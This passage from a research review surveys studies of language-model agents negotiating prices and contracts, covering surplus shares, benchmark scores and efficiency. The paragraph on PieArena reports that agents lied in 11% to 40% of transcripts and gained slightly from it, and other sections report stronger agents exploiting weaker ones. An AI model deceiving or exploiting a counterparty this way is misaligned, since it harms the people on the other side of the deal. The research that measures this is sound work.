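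An agent received 45 points for any valid deal and up to 55 more in proportion to its share of the surplus, and the total shrank by 1% with each additional round. All five models scored higher as sellers than as buyers.

| Model | Score as seller | Score as buyer | Deal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.6 | 57.6 | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 84.5 | 56.4 | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 81.7 | 54.8 | 100% |
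| Qwen3-14B | 82.4 | 39.2 | 87.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59.2 | 52.7 | 87.5% |

A deal with no gain still earns close to 45 points, so the buyers' scores are worse than they look. Claude Opus 4.5's scores correspond to roughly three quarters of the surplus as a seller and one quarter as a buyer. The weaker models do not fit a simple ranking. Qwen3-14B sold about as well as the leading models but bought much worse, while Llama-3.1-8B sold poorly but bought almost as well as GPT-5.2. Liu and colleagues ran each task only once, so small differences are unreliable, but four of the five models scored at least 26 points higher as sellers than as buyers, which is unlikely to be chance.

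The cause of the seller's advantage is less clear. Bergemann and colleagues attribute the advantage in their tournament to the rule that the seller posts the first price. In *AgenticPay* the buyer speaks first in each round, so that rule cannot be the whole explanation. Liu and colleagues suggest that models learn from text containing more persuasive sales talk than advice on shrewd buying, but they did not test this. The scoring system also rewards speed, which may encourage buyers to settle early.

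Weak agents also sometimes failed to agree at all. Against a copy of itself, Llama-3.1-8B reached a deal in only 51.4% of the 111 tasks, and in 46.3% of the failures the two sides had come within 5 units of each other on price. The leading models always reached a deal in self-play. Llama's deal rate was 87.5% in cross-play, which suggests that a stronger opponent can help it close some of these deals, although the simpler tasks probably account for part of the improvement. A principal whose agent would otherwise fail to reach a deal could be better off with a more capable opponent, even if that opponent takes the larger share.

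Liu and colleagues later rebuilt the benchmark around 160 tasks and newer models. The agents now agreed on several contract terms as well as price, for purchases such as taxi rides, restaurant meals and apartment rentals. Sellers no longer had the advantage with every model. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 45.4 as a buyer and 37.9 as a seller, and GPT-5.4 was nearly even at 34.7 and 33.0. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the open model Qwen3-VL-32B still did better as sellers. Because the models and the tasks both changed, either could explain the difference from the earlier results. The agents also left much of the possible joint gain unrealized. On a scale from 0 to 1, Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 0.54 and the weakest model 0.29.

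### Business-school cases

Zhu and colleagues built PieArena from cases taught in negotiation courses for business students. In one, a homeowner and a contractor haggle over the price of a job. In another, a recruiter and a candidate negotiate the terms of a job offer, such as salary, start date and location. In the third, an inventor licenses a product to a firm that is less optimistic about getting regulatory approval for it. Suppose the firm puts the chance of approval at 20% and the inventor puts it at 60%. The firm would expect a $100,000 bonus, payable only on approval, to cost it $20,000 on average, while the inventor would value the bonus at $60,000. Both can gain by their own estimates if the inventor accepts a lower upfront fee in exchange for the bonus.

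Thirteen models met in every combination, six times in each role for each case. The statistical model that ranks them resembles Elo, but it predicts how the surplus will be divided instead of who will win:

Expected share of A = 1 / (1 + e^−(skill of A − skill of B + order effect + role effect))

The order effect corrects for which agent speaks first, and the role effect corrects for cases that favour one side. Zhu and colleagues estimated all the values together from the full set of negotiations, so the sequence of matches does not affect the ranking, whereas it does in ordinary Elo. On negotiations not used in the estimation, the method's squared error was about a quarter lower than Elo's.

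The corrections for role and speaking order mattered. In the price-haggling case, one of two equally skilled models would get 62% of the surplus because of its role alone. Speaking first was a slight disadvantage, since the first speaker's expected share against an otherwise equal agent was 46%. This fits poorly with the idea that whoever sets the anchor generally has an advantage, although the first speaker does not have to name a price.

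GPT-5 was the clear leader on price, with a skill estimate of 0.46, and Baidu's ERNIE-4.5 was last at −0.55. The difference of 1.01 implies that GPT-5 would take about 73% of the surplus between them if neither had an advantage from role or order. But skill at haggling over price did not reliably predict skill in the other cases. Claude Opus 4.5 ranked eleventh of thirteen on price but first when the negotiation had several issues. Its expected share against GPT-5 was 31% on price and 54% on the other two cases, though its advantage in those two is within the margin of error.

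Newer models did not always negotiate better. Over all three cases, GPT-5 ranked clearly above its successor, GPT-5.2. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the weakest buyer in the earlier tournament, came fourth in this one, but the estimate behind that rank was too close to those of several rivals to separate them. It also completed only 84.3% of its negotiations, compared with 96.1% for GPT-5.

These gaps probably understate the differences among the models people can choose, because Zhu and colleagues started with 326 models and screened out those that failed to walk away from an impossible sale or could not complete a job-offer case. Even among the remaining models, ERNIE-4.5 kept to its limits in only 95.0% of cases, while the leading models did so every time.

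In a similar job-offer case, each model negotiated with a copy of itself to test how well it found joint gains. GPT-5 obtained 96% of the highest possible joint total, compared with 75% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 87% for 23 pairs of business students. The models with the highest joint totals were not always those that claimed the most from others. Claude Opus 4.5 reached only 80%, despite its good results when competing for a share in cases with several issues. Software that helped the agents plan and keep track of the other side's preferences raised the totals of several weaker models.

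Lying seems to have brought only a small advantage. Other language models judged the transcripts, and the agents' lie rates ranged from about 11% for Grok-4 to 40% for Gemini 3 Pro. In the cases with several issues, an agent that lied one standard deviation more than its opponent took about 2 percentage points more of the surplus. Agents lied more often when price was the only issue, possibly because claims about costs or rival quotes are hard to check.

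The study also set GPT-5 against students who had taken the negotiation course. In 68 negotiations over a small property, GPT-5 took 60.3% of the surplus as the buyer, with students as the sellers. The students never played the buyer, so the result does not fully separate skill from role, but selling was usually the easier role in the tournaments between models. In 40 negotiations over a job offer, with roles assigned at random, the students took 53.8% and GPT-5 46.2%. That difference was not statistically significant, even though the students had just been coached in negotiating several issues at once.

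## Experiments that raise capability step by step

The tournaments each compared five to thirteen models, too few to separate the effect of capability from each model's bargaining style. Zhang and colleagues ran over 5,000 games with more than 30 models to trace how results change as capability increases. They varied the agents' capability (by LMArena Elo and reasoning budget), the number of agents (up to ten) and how much the agents' interests conflicted. They asked whether a more capable agent increases the joint gain or takes an unfair share of it from a weaker one.

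### The three games

In item allocation, the agents divide a set of items that they may value differently, like the books, hats and balls of the 2017 experiments. In treaty bargaining, they negotiate the terms of a diplomatic agreement. In participatory budgeting, they decide which shared projects to fund and who pays for them, as residents of some cities do with part of the public budget.

In the first game, competition is higher when the agents value the same items. Suppose agent A values three items at 6, 3 and 1. If agent B values them the same way, their payoffs add up to 10 however they divide the items, so every point A gains is a point B loses. If B values them at 1, 3 and 6, each can take its favourite, and the total can reach 15. Zhang and colleagues found that total payoffs fell as competition increased. Part of that fall occurs because the highest possible total is lower when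 agents want the same items, so it does not show that they bargained worse.

### Measuring exploitation

An agent can earn a high payoff without exploiting anyone, for example by valuing the items more or finding a trade that helps both sides. The study therefore used an exploitation index, which compares payoffs with a fair baseline calculated for each game. In item allocation and treaty bargaining, the baseline is the Nash bargaining solution, the deal with the highest product of the agents' gains.

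When B values the items at 1, 3 and 6, the fair outcome gives each agent its favourite and decides the middle item by coin flip. Each agent then expects 6 points plus half of 3, or 7.5. If A always gets the middle item, A scores 9 and B scores 6. The total is still 15, so the outcome is just as efficient, but A gets 1.5 points more than the fair baseline and B gets 1.5 less.

Exploitation shows up only over many games, when the stronger agent gets the middle item more than half the time. A single game that ends 9 to 6 is not evidence of exploitation, because the middle item has to go to someone and the coin toss might have given it to A anyway. This is one reason such a study needs thousands of games.

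The index uses a different baseline for shared projects, because everyone benefits from the same bridge or park and the agents can be unequal only in what they pay. This baseline is Lindahl cost sharing, in which each participant pays in proportion to its benefit. *Nash Core in Multiwinner Election* (2026) defines the underlying idea through personal prices. Each participant has its own price for each project, set so that everyone, spending an equal part of the budget, would choose the same projects.

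Suppose a project costs $90 and is worth $120 to A and $60 to B. If they split the cost in proportion to benefit, A pays $60 and B pays $30, which leaves A with a gain of $60 and B with a gain of $30. If A persuades B to pay $50, A gains $80 and B only $10. B is still better off than without the project, so a reservation price would not have prevented this deal.

### A larger total and a less equal split

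Zhang and colleagues found that more capable agents raised joint efficiency and also extracted more from weaker agents, and that the two effects grew together. This result supports both sides of the dispute over whether capability determines how much agents have to share or how they divide it.

Whether the weaker agent's principal gains or loses depends on which effect is larger. To illustrate with invented probabilities, suppose that two weak agents in the item example never discover what the other wants, and in effect toss a coin for each item.

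| What happens | A expects | B expects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A coin decides every item | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Each takes its favourite, a coin decides the middle item | 7.5 | 7.5 | 15 |
| Each takes its favourite, A always gets the middle item | 9 | 6 | 15 |
| As above, but in one game out of four A talks B out of everything | 9.25 | 4.5 | 13.75 |

Replacing A with a more capable agent might move the pair from the first row to the third. B then gets less than its fair share of 7.5, but more than the 5 it got against an equally weak opponent. If the new agent bargains hard enough to produce the last row, the total is still well above 10, but B gets less than 5. Zhang and colleagues conclude that choosing a more capable agent does not guarantee a Pareto improvement, which is a change that benefits someone and harms nobody.

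They also found that stronger agents shift from fair to exploitative play, exceeding the fair baseline, only above a certain level of capability. Some models that principals could already use were past that level. A study limited to weaker models might have found only the gain in efficiency and concluded that everyone benefits from better agents.

When competition was high, a model with a higher capability rating sometimes did worse than one with a lower rating. A likely reason is that holding out wins points when the two sides want the same things but also loses deals, as it did for o3 when selling consumer goods.

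A trend across 30 models can have many exceptions. In the supply-chain study, models from the same company shared a bargaining style that could outweigh their capability. Still, the stronger of two models from one company did take more. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* kept GPT-5.2 as the seller and replaced a GPT-5.2 buyer with the weaker GPT-5-mini. The buyer's share fell from 37.9% to 35.2%, a small loss for a full step down in product tier. A principal choosing between two particular models should therefore expect the general trend to hold only on average.

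### Treaties, shared projects and larger groups

When agents differed in capability, outcomes stayed more stable in treaty bargaining than in the other two games. This may be because a treaty applies the same terms to everyone who signs it. If a term can take intermediate values, such as a tariff between 0% and 10%, the midpoint is an obvious compromise that even a weak agent can propose and defend, whereas an indivisible item goes entirely to the agent that argues better.

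An earlier version of the study, a Princeton thesis from April 2026, however, found stronger signs of exploitation in item allocation and diplomatic accords than in participatory budgeting. Both versions' findings can be true, since stronger agents could take an unfair share of treaties on average without taking much more as the capability gap widens. The later version may also have changed the models or the analysis. It is too early to assume that a treaty format protects weaker agents.

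The thesis found that coordination was the main problem in participatory budgeting under scarcity. Suppose three agents each value a $90 project at $50, and each offers $25 towards it. They raise only $75, so the project fails, and each misses the $20 gain it would have had if all three had paid $30. No agent exploited another, so an index of exploitation would not measure this loss, which is why Zhang and colleagues also report efficiency.

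It is uncertain whether more capable agents contribute more to shared projects. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) tested models of increasing size in a public-goods game, in which each player decides how much of its money to put into a pot that benefits everyone. In the Qwen3 family, the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters contributed everything by the final round, while the 14-billion model contributed half and the 32-billion model contributed nothing. In the older Qwen2.5 family, contributions rose with size, from 48% at 7 billion parameters to 79% at 14 billion. Both families come from the same laboratory, so the effect of size is inconsistent even among one developer's models.

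With more than two agents, more capable agents kept their advantage, and it sometimes grew, though the thesis calls these experiments preliminary. It attributes the growth to focal points and coalitions. A focal point is an option that people converge on because it stands out, and in a group of ten, an agent that proposes the first clear plan may supply it. A coalition allows a capable agent to leave others out. If three agents divide $90 and any two can approve a division, one agent can offer a partner $35, slightly more than an equal share, keep $55, and leave the third with nothing. If all three had to agree, the third could block this division.

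Adding parties can help or harm a weak agent. Extra bidders help a weak seller, but in a group that decides jointly, extra members give a stronger agent more partners to choose from.

### Whether more reasoning helps

The other way to raise capability is to let the same model think for longer. Zhang and colleagues found that this did not reliably improve bargaining results, but Hakimov, Bernard and colleagues (2025) seem to have found the opposite in *The Price of Thought*. They had models negotiate with copies of themselves in English, German and Italian, with reasoning switched on or off.

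The three games mostly tested cooperation. The first was a version of the item game, and in half its instances the players were told to maximise their joint score. In the second, two players each saw only their own grid and had to move letters until both grids matched. In the third, two passengers in a sinking balloon had to agree which objects to keep within a weight limit. Each model's score, from 0 to 100, combined how often it completed a game within the rules with how good the result was.

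| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 61.1 | 92.5 |
| GPT-5-mini | 61.4 | 90.5 |
| Claude 4 | 62.6 | 86.6 |
| Qwen-3 | 19.0 | 75.0 |
| Nemotron-9B | 10.8 | 15.2 |
| Llama-70B | 35.7 | 15.1 |

GPT-5 gained 31.4 points at about four times the cost. Llama-70B was the exception, but its reasoning version was a separate model retrained on DeepSeek-R1's output, so the two versions differ in training as well as thinking time.

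These scores measure what the two copies achieve together. In Hakimov and colleagues' example of the item game, the players share a book, two hats and two balls. Player A values a ball at 4, a hat at 1 and the book at nothing, and player B values the book at 6 and everything else at 1. They agree that A takes the balls and a hat, for 9 points, and B takes the book and a hat, for 7. If A had persuaded B to give up the second hat, the result would have been 10 to 6. The total would still be 16, the highest possible, so the score would be the same.

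The balloon game's scoring penalises one-sided results because it uses the harmonic mean, which is lower than the ordinary average when two numbers are unequal. The score is 60 if both players reach 60% of their best possible payoff, but 45 if one reaches 90% and the other 30%. A model that used its reasoning to exploit its partner would therefore have scored worse.

Reasoning can therefore help two agents find a good deal without helping either one get a larger share of it. The self-play design could not have shown an advantage for one agent, because both copies had the same reasoning mode. Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, tested whether a larger reasoning budget improved bargaining results among agents that differed. Hakimov and colleagues compared some reasoning with none, which is probably a more important change than increasing the budget. Much of the benefit seems to come from eliminating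 failures. In the English item game, Claude 4 scored 90.1 without reasoning and 94.4 with it. In the English balloon game, which requires adding up weights and values, its score rose from 26.2 to 83.8.

An experiment in *When LLM Agents Negotiate* supports this explanation. GPT-5.2 negotiated supply contracts with itself 240 times at each of three levels of reasoning effort. It always reached a deal, and at every level it obtained 97% to 98% of the possible surplus before accounting for delay, which left almost no room for more reasoning to improve the terms. Higher effort shortened the talks from 2.95 rounds to 2.53. Because delay reduced the value of a deal, the share of the surplus remaining after delay rose from 70.7% to 78.5%. The buyer's share fell from 41.4% to 36.5%, but this difference could be due to chance.

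*Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents negotiate better when they know what their opponent wants. Two reasoning models, Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-R1, negotiated car sales with ten terms, including price, delivery date and warranty. In some runs, one side received a ranked summary of the other's priorities. The agents' written reasoning showed that they understood these priorities early, but the informed side did not reliably gain. When only the seller had the summary, the buyer's payoff rose and the seller's fell, because the seller used the information to accommodate the buyer without demanding enough in return. The first price that either side proposed predicted the final deal much better than the agents' priorities did.

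Cosentino and colleagues then required agents to name something to concede and something to demand before each offer. The individual offers looked more strategic, but the agreements were no more efficient. A larger token budget may likewise fail to improve agreements if a model spends it on describing the opponent more fully. Researchers can also direct the agent to use the computation for a specific task, such as simulating its opponent's replies, which is one of the methods for protecting weaker agents. PieArena's planning software helped several weaker models but brought diminishing returns for the leading ones.

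### A chat rating as the measure of capability

Zhang and colleagues base their main finding on LMArena Elo, a rating of chat answers. One clear merit of this rating is that it comes from outside the games. If models were ranked by their bargaining payoffs, the higher-ranked ones would earn more by definition. Nothing in the method guarantees that chat ratings correlate with payoffs, so a correlation between them is informative.

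Random errors in the ratings usually make the measured relationship weaker, so the true effect of capability could be larger. Systematic errors are harder to correct. *Re-evaluating Open-Ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Liu, Gemp and colleagues, 2025) showed that Elo-based systems can reinforce biases in the questions and votes they collect. If a company inflated its rating by testing many variants, its models would also appear worse at bargaining than their ratings would predict.

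The rating may also reward persuasiveness. The forum post *What is LMArena actually measuring* suggests this as one of several possible reasons why models released in mid-2025 scored higher than their release dates predicted. If so, the ratings might predict bargaining results partly because both depend on persuading people or other models. The scaling result would still hold, but it would be weaker evidence about general ability. Comparing how well chat ratings and mathematics or programming scores predict the same payoffs would help to settle this.

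Training experiments provide the clearest evidence that bargaining skill can diverge from general ability. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes a 30-billion-parameter model trained to negotiate with rewards based on the economic value of its deals. It obtained more than twice as much surplus as GPT-5.4 at high reasoning effort, a far more capable model in general. A principal who relied on chat ratings would have judged the trained model to be the weaker side. The model also remained effective against hostile opponents and against stronger ones it had not met in training.

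## Bargaining measured against a calculated optimum

If researchers can calculate the best possible contract before two agents negotiate, they can score separately how much of the possible surplus the agents created and how they divided it. Without that calculation, researchers can see which agent got more, but not how much the two could have got together. An even split, for example, might be of a poor contract, and an uneven split might be of an excellent one.

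*When LLM Agents Negotiate*, a supply-chain study by Chen Liang and Fasheng Xu, compares bargaining outcomes with a calculated optimum for nine models from three providers in 9,840 negotiations. Its main conclusion is that capability determines how much value agents create, while the provider is a better predictor of who captures it.

### A contract with a known best answer

In the game, a seller makes a product for $30 a unit and a buyer resells it for $60. They negotiate the number of units and the total payment. The buyer must order before customers arrive, and unsold units are worthless. Average demand is either 80 units or 40, with a standard deviation of 10. Only the buyer knows which applies, and the seller considers the two averages equally likely.

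The size of the order determines the surplus. With high demand, the best order is 80 units, of which the buyer expects to sell about 76, for $4,561. Subtracting the production cost of $2,400 leaves a surplus of $2,161. An order of 60 units would create $1,795, or 83% of the maximum. The payment only determines how the two sides split the surplus. If the buyer pays $4,000 for the 80 units, the seller gains $1,600 and the buyer gains $561.

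A buyer with high demand has a reason to pretend it is low, since the seller might then accept a smaller payment. The benchmark is therefore a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, in which each side plays its best strategy given its beliefs and updates those beliefs by the rules of probability. Liang and Xu used a solution from earlier research for negotiations that the seller opens, and derived their own for those that the buyer opens. In equilibrium, a low-demand buyer orders slightly less than the ideal 40 units, which discourages a high-demand buyer from posing as a low-demand one. Rational agents would always reach a deal, in 1.25 rounds on average, and would lose almost none of the surplus.

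The agents received all the formulas and numbers but no advice on tactics. They alternated offers for up to ten rounds, could add messages, and were told to reject any contract with an expected loss. Each further round cut the value of a deal to an agent by 10%, 30% or 60%, depending on the patience level set in its prompt.

### Capability and the size of the surplus

In the 2,160 main negotiations, each model bargained with a copy of itself. The tiers rank each provider's models from its best, or flagship, down to one from the previous generation.

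| Tier | Models | Possible surplus obtained | After the cost of delay | Loss-making deals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagship | GPT-5.2, Gemini-3-Pro, Qwen3-Max | 98.9% | 65.3% | 0.0% |
| Mid-tier | GPT-5-mini, Gemini-3-Flash, Qwen3-32B | 96.4% | 68.0% | 0.6% |
| Baseline | GPT-4o-mini, Gemini-2.5-Flash, Qwen2.5-14B | 91.0% | 65.4% | 19.2% |

Flagship models created more surplus than baseline models when there was no penalty for delay. But they also negotiated for longer, averaging 3.25 rounds compared with 2.75, and their lead disappeared once the surplus was discounted for delay. Liang and Xu treat the discounted figures as a stress test, not as an estimate of what delay costs a real firm.

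Surplus also varied widely among the models in the baseline average. Gemini-2.5-Flash obtained 98.7% of the possible surplus, as much as Qwen3-Max and slightly more than GPT-5.2. GPT-4o-mini obtained 84.6% and Qwen2.5-14B 89.8%. These two also made most of the loss-making deals, at rates of 36.2% and 20.0%, compared with 2.9% for Gemini-2.5-Flash. They are the only two of the nine that do not reason before answering, but they are also the oldest, so either difference could be the cause. Among deals in which neither side lost money, tier explained only about 5% of the variation in surplus, so the capability result mostly reflects the weakest models.

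Many of the losses came from bad arithmetic. One low-demand buyer offered $2,400 for 40 units and reasoned that this left it a small profit, but its expected revenue was $2,161, so it stood to lose $239. Since 40 units was the ideal order, the contract would still create the full surplus of $961, with the seller gaining $1,200. A deal can therefore get a perfect score for creating value even when one side breaks its limit. Buyers accepted losses in 5.1% of deals and sellers in 1.4%, probably because a seller only has to multiply its unit cost by the quantity, while a buyer has to estimate sales under uncertain demand. GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-14B broke their limits without pressure from a stronger opponent, unlike the weaker sellers in Bergemann and colleagues' tournament.

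### Who captured the surplus

When each model bargained against itself, buyers took an average of 40% of the surplus with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's Qwen models. Qwen3-Max had the most extreme split, with the buyer taking 91%. Since both sides were the same model, these figures cannot show whether capability helps an agent take more from its opponent.

Liang and Xu therefore also ran 1,440 negotiations between flagships from different providers. The table gives the buyer's share for every pairing, including self-play.

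| Seller | GPT-5.2 as buyer | Gemini-3-Pro as buyer | Qwen3-Max as buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 37.9% | 54.3% | 59.1% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 43.0% | 53.9% | 61.2% |
| Qwen3-Max | 66.4% | 79.0% | 91.4% |

Qwen3-Max was by far the weakest seller, keeping 33.6% of the surplus against GPT-5.2 and 21.0% against Gemini-3-Pro, but as a buyer it took the largest share against every seller. Its negotiations with the other two flagships averaged more than four rounds when it bought and just over two when it sold. The pair also created less of the possible surplus when Qwen3-Max sold (91.9% with GPT-5.2 and 94.0% with Gemini-3-Pro) than when it bought (over 98%).

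The agents' written reasoning suggests why. As a seller, Qwen3-Max tended to respond passively with its cost plus a margin. GPT-5.2 reasoned about fair splits, while Gemini-3-Pro opened by claiming 82% to 92% of the surplus.

Averaging each pair's results over both roles gives a consistent order. Gemini-3-Pro took about 56% against GPT-5.2 and 59% against Qwen3-Max, and GPT-5.2 took 54% against Qwen3-Max. Gemini-3-Pro also created the most surplus in self-play, at 99.8%, but three models are too few to establish that models better at creating value also capture more of it.

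A further 480 negotiations paired GPT-5.2 with GPT-5-mini, a lower-tier model from the same provider. GPT-5.2 took 64.8% of the surplus as seller and 52.3% as buyer, or about 59% on average. The dollar figures help show whether the weaker agent's principal gains or loses overall when the opponent is stronger, which the scaling experiments left open.

| GPT-5-mini's opponent | GPT-5-mini's profit as buyer | GPT-5-mini's profit as seller | Joint profit |
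|---|---|---|---|
| Its own copy | $655 | $777 | $1,432 |
| GPT-5.2 | $562 | $680 | $1,493 to $1,504 |

Before delay costs are subtracted, the stronger opponent raised the joint profit by $60 to $70 but left GPT-5-mini's principal with over $90 less in either role. The capability gap did affect who gained in this pairing.

### Whether capability rank predicts who gains

Liang and Xu conclude that a provider's bargaining profile can override capability, but their evidence for this is limited. The study has no common scale for comparing models across providers. All the matches between providers were between flagships, which share the same rank, so rank could not have predicted a winner. Pairing Gemini-3-Flash with Qwen3-Max, for example, would have tested the claim directly.

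The matches show that models with the same label can differ greatly in strength. Gemini-3-Pro's average advantage over Qwen3-Max was about the same as GPT-5.2's over a model one tier below it. A model's strength can also depend heavily on its role.

This last point seems to conflict with the tournament by Bergemann and colleagues, where o3 came first and Gemini 2.5 Pro second as both buyers and sellers. This may be partly because the tournament prompts included advice on tactics, which could override a tendency such as selling at cost plus a margin. In the supply-chain study, the providers ranked in the same order when Liang and Xu restricted agents to numerical offers or removed discounting from the prompts, so the ranking does not depend on one wording.

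The games also reward different skills. In the tournament, price was the only issue and the seller named the first price, which favours a model that opens high. In the supply game, the seller does not know how much surplus is available, so a cautious seller has more reason to keep its price close to its cost.

The choice of models probably matters most. The tournament included no Qwen model, and without Qwen3-Max the supply-chain results look much like the tournament's, since Gemini-3-Pro took more than GPT-5.2 in both roles. The tournament also had models below its two leaders whose performance depended on their role. Its ranking was based on the bargaining results, so it cannot show that general capability explains why some models did well in both roles.

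The two studies suggest that capability affects more than the size of the surplus. A more capable model from the same provider took more of it, and differences in bargaining style between providers were about as large as a difference of one tier. A firm choosing between providers would learn more from trying each model in its intended role than from comparing tiers.

### Bargaining against a program

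When two models negotiate, a poor result may be due to the agent or to an unusually tough opponent. *TERMS-Bench* removes this ambiguity by replacing the opponent with a program. The program has a hidden reservation price, a level of urgency and a conciliatory, neutral or aggressive stance. Fixed formulas based on these determine which offers it accepts, how fast it concedes and when it leaves. GPT-5.2 puts the program's decisions into words but cannot change them. Each of 13 agents faced the same 1,800 price negotiations, a third of which had no price that suited both sides.

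Because the researchers knew the formulas, they could calculate the best strategy by working backwards from the last round. Each step balances a better price against the risk that the program will refuse it. The strategy is optimal only against this program, which does not learn or invent new tactics as another model might.

Price was the only issue and the leading agents closed nearly every feasible deal, so they differed almost entirely in how much value they captured. Claude Opus 4.6 earned 76% of what the calculated strategy would have earned, GPT-5.5 67% and ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro 57%. GPT-4o-mini earned 22% and closed only about half of the feasible deals. A simple rule that gave up 30% of its remaining bargaining room with every offer earned 43%.

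Newer or larger models were not always better. Claude Opus 4.7 captured slightly less than its predecessor, and Gemma-4-31B, an open Google model with 31 billion parameters, matched the company's Gemini-3.1-Pro.

The researchers also tested why agents fell short. In some runs they gave each agent the exact probabilities of the program's hidden values, and in others the values themselves. For Claude Opus 4.6, the probabilities closed 18% of the gap to the calculated strategy and the true values closed another 53%. The remaining 29% came from failing to make the best use of full information. For GPT-4o-mini, this failure accounted for 98% of a much larger gap, so telling it more about its opponent would help very little.

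All 13 agents captured less surplus when the tone of the program's messages reflected its true stance than when the messages revealed little. The losses ranged from 0.9% to 6.3% of the surplus. The researchers attribute the losses to agents conceding too much to a friendly opponent and reacting badly to a pushy one.

One experiment measured these differences in dollars by having agents act as merchants in 192 purchasing scenarios with resale values and overheads. Claude Opus 4.6 earned $68,592, while the best fixed rule earned $48,776. GPT-4o-mini missed 80% of the possible profit. It walked away from 66% of the negotiations, and about a third of the deals it closed lost money. In a longer simulation, where each merchant carried its cash from one purchase to the next and paid running costs, half of GPT-4o-mini's runs ended in bankruptcy.

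### Information that agents do not turn into gains

A similar problem appeared in the car sales studied by Cosentino and colleagues, which involved negotiating many terms. By the middle of a negotiation, over 70% of what informed buyers had inferred about the seller's main priorities was correct, but they had difficulty using this information.

The study scored each agent from 0 for its worst feasible contract to 1 for its ideal one. Telling only the seller what the buyer wanted raised the buyer's average from 0.650 to 0.719 and lowered the seller's from 0.446 to 0.402. These averages cover only completed deals, and the failure rate rose from 13% to 22%. If each failure counts as zero, the buyer's average barely changes, from 0.57 to 0.56, while the seller's falls from 0.39 to 0.31. The increase in failures could be due to chance, since there were only 100 negotiations per condition. When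 DeepSeek-R1 replaced Qwen3-235B, failures did not increase, but the buyer's average still rose.

Sellers lost value through their concessions. When the two sides wanted different car models, interiors, warranties or service packages, buyers got their choice in 63% to 91% of cases. Sellers who gave way on the car model or interior did not charge more for it, and their final prices were on average within $1,000 of those in deals where the buyer gave way. The prompts may have encouraged these concessions by telling both agents that reaching a deal was important and that any deal above their limit was better than none.

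The information did help the agents create value. When both sides had it, the sum of their scores rose from 1.096 to 1.148, and their contracts came closer to the point where no change could benefit one side without hurting the other. An agent may use knowledge of its opponent to find a contract that is better for both without gaining an advantage over that opponent.

Requiring agents to plan a trade before each offer did not solve the problem, and one exchange shows why. The buyer offered to change the down payment in return for a $7,000 allowance on its old car. The seller answered by offering free accessories if the allowance went back to $5,000. Each proposal was a sensible trade on its own, but the agents did not build on each other's offers.

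### Bargaining position

An agent can also fail to use the strength of its position. Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Rationalis?*, had four small OpenAI models negotiate with copies of themselves over a house with an asking price of $240,000. The seller would accept no less than $225,000 and the buyer would pay no more than $235,000. People in an earlier experiment with the same house typically settled at $230,000, midway between the two limits. GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini typically settled at $225,000, which gave the buyer the entire surplus. With several of the models, the seller often revealed its limit early, despite instructions not to.

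The researchers then varied each party's bargaining position. A strong party had a good alternative to the deal and little time pressure, while a weak party had a poor alternative and a pressing deadline. The table shows the median price when one party's position changed and the other's stayed neutral.

| Position | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4.1-nano | GPT-4o-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong seller | $232,500 | $235,000 | $225,000 | $226,300 |
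| Weak seller | $232,500 | $235,000 | $225,000 | $235,000 |
| Strong buyer | $230,000 | $235,000 | $225,000 | $235,000 |
| Weak buyer | $233,800 | $235,000 | $225,000 | $233,800 |

Two of the models settled at the same price regardless of bargaining position. With o4-mini, sellers in a weak position got $8,700 more than those in a strong one. Only GPT-4.1-mini's buyers did clearly better from a strong position. Background details had a larger effect on that model's prices, since its median price was $225,000 in all these cases when the prompt left out the description of the house and nearby sales.

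A difference in time pressure should favour the more patient side, even though not every alternative should change the price. The agents in the supply-chain study did respond to patience when their prompts stated it as a number, though less than they should have. In equilibrium, the buyer would get about 91% of the surplus when the buyer was much more patient and 13% when the seller was, but the actual shares were 71% and 40%. Those models were mostly more capable than the four that negotiated over the house, and they had an explicit formula for the cost of delay, so either difference could explain why they responded better.

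Shah and colleagues also state that better models do not negotiate better, but their experiment cannot show this. They tested four small models from one provider, each only against itself, and every deal within the two limits created the same $10,000 of surplus. In *TERMS-Bench*, where models faced a common opponent, Claude Opus 4.6 captured more than three times as much surplus as GPT-4o-mini.

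## Experiments that vary the instructions and hold the model fixed

A principal with a weaker agent might try to compensate with better instructions. The tournaments could not test whether this works, because they gave every model much the same instructions. Two large experiments instead ran every agent on the same model, with instructions from different people.

### The MIT competition

In February 2025, Michelle Vaccaro, Jared Curhan and colleagues held an open competition to write instructions for negotiating agents. MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) reports entrants from over 40 countries. Of the 278 people who took part, nearly a third had considerable or extensive negotiating experience, and 197 reached the final round. Every agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, one of the weakest bargainers in both the supply-chain study and *TERMS-Bench*. The organisers told the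 model to pretend it had never learned anything about negotiation and to rely only on the entrant's advice.

The agents haggled over a used table in the first round. In the final, they negotiated an employment contract, a rental contract and the price of a used chair. Every agent met every other agent in both roles, for a total of 180,098 negotiations.

In the chair sale, the seller could return the chair to a shop for $40 and the buyer could get a similar one for $120, so the surplus was $80. The average agent gained $27.64, counting failed negotiations as zero. The worst agent averaged $9.80 and the best $49.13, but these extremes exaggerate the usual effect of instructions, since one entrant told the agent to be the worst negotiator possible. The standard deviation between agents was $4.59, so an agent one standard deviation above the average earned about $32, or 17% more than the average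 agent, though both used the same model.

GPT-4.5 scored each set of instructions from 0 to 100 for warmth (friendliness and empathy) and for dominance (assertiveness and firmness). One of the organisers scored a fifth of the sets by hand and largely agreed with GPT-4.5's scores. The table shows how much an agent's own result changed, on average, with 50 more points of either trait. A failed negotiation counts as $0 for furniture and 500 points for a contract.

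| Exercise | Average result | Warmth, all negotiations | Warmth, completed deals | Dominance, all negotiations | Dominance, completed deals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used table | $37 | +$6 | −$6 | no clear effect | no clear effect |
| Used chair | $28 | +$3 | no clear effect | +$3 | +$4 |
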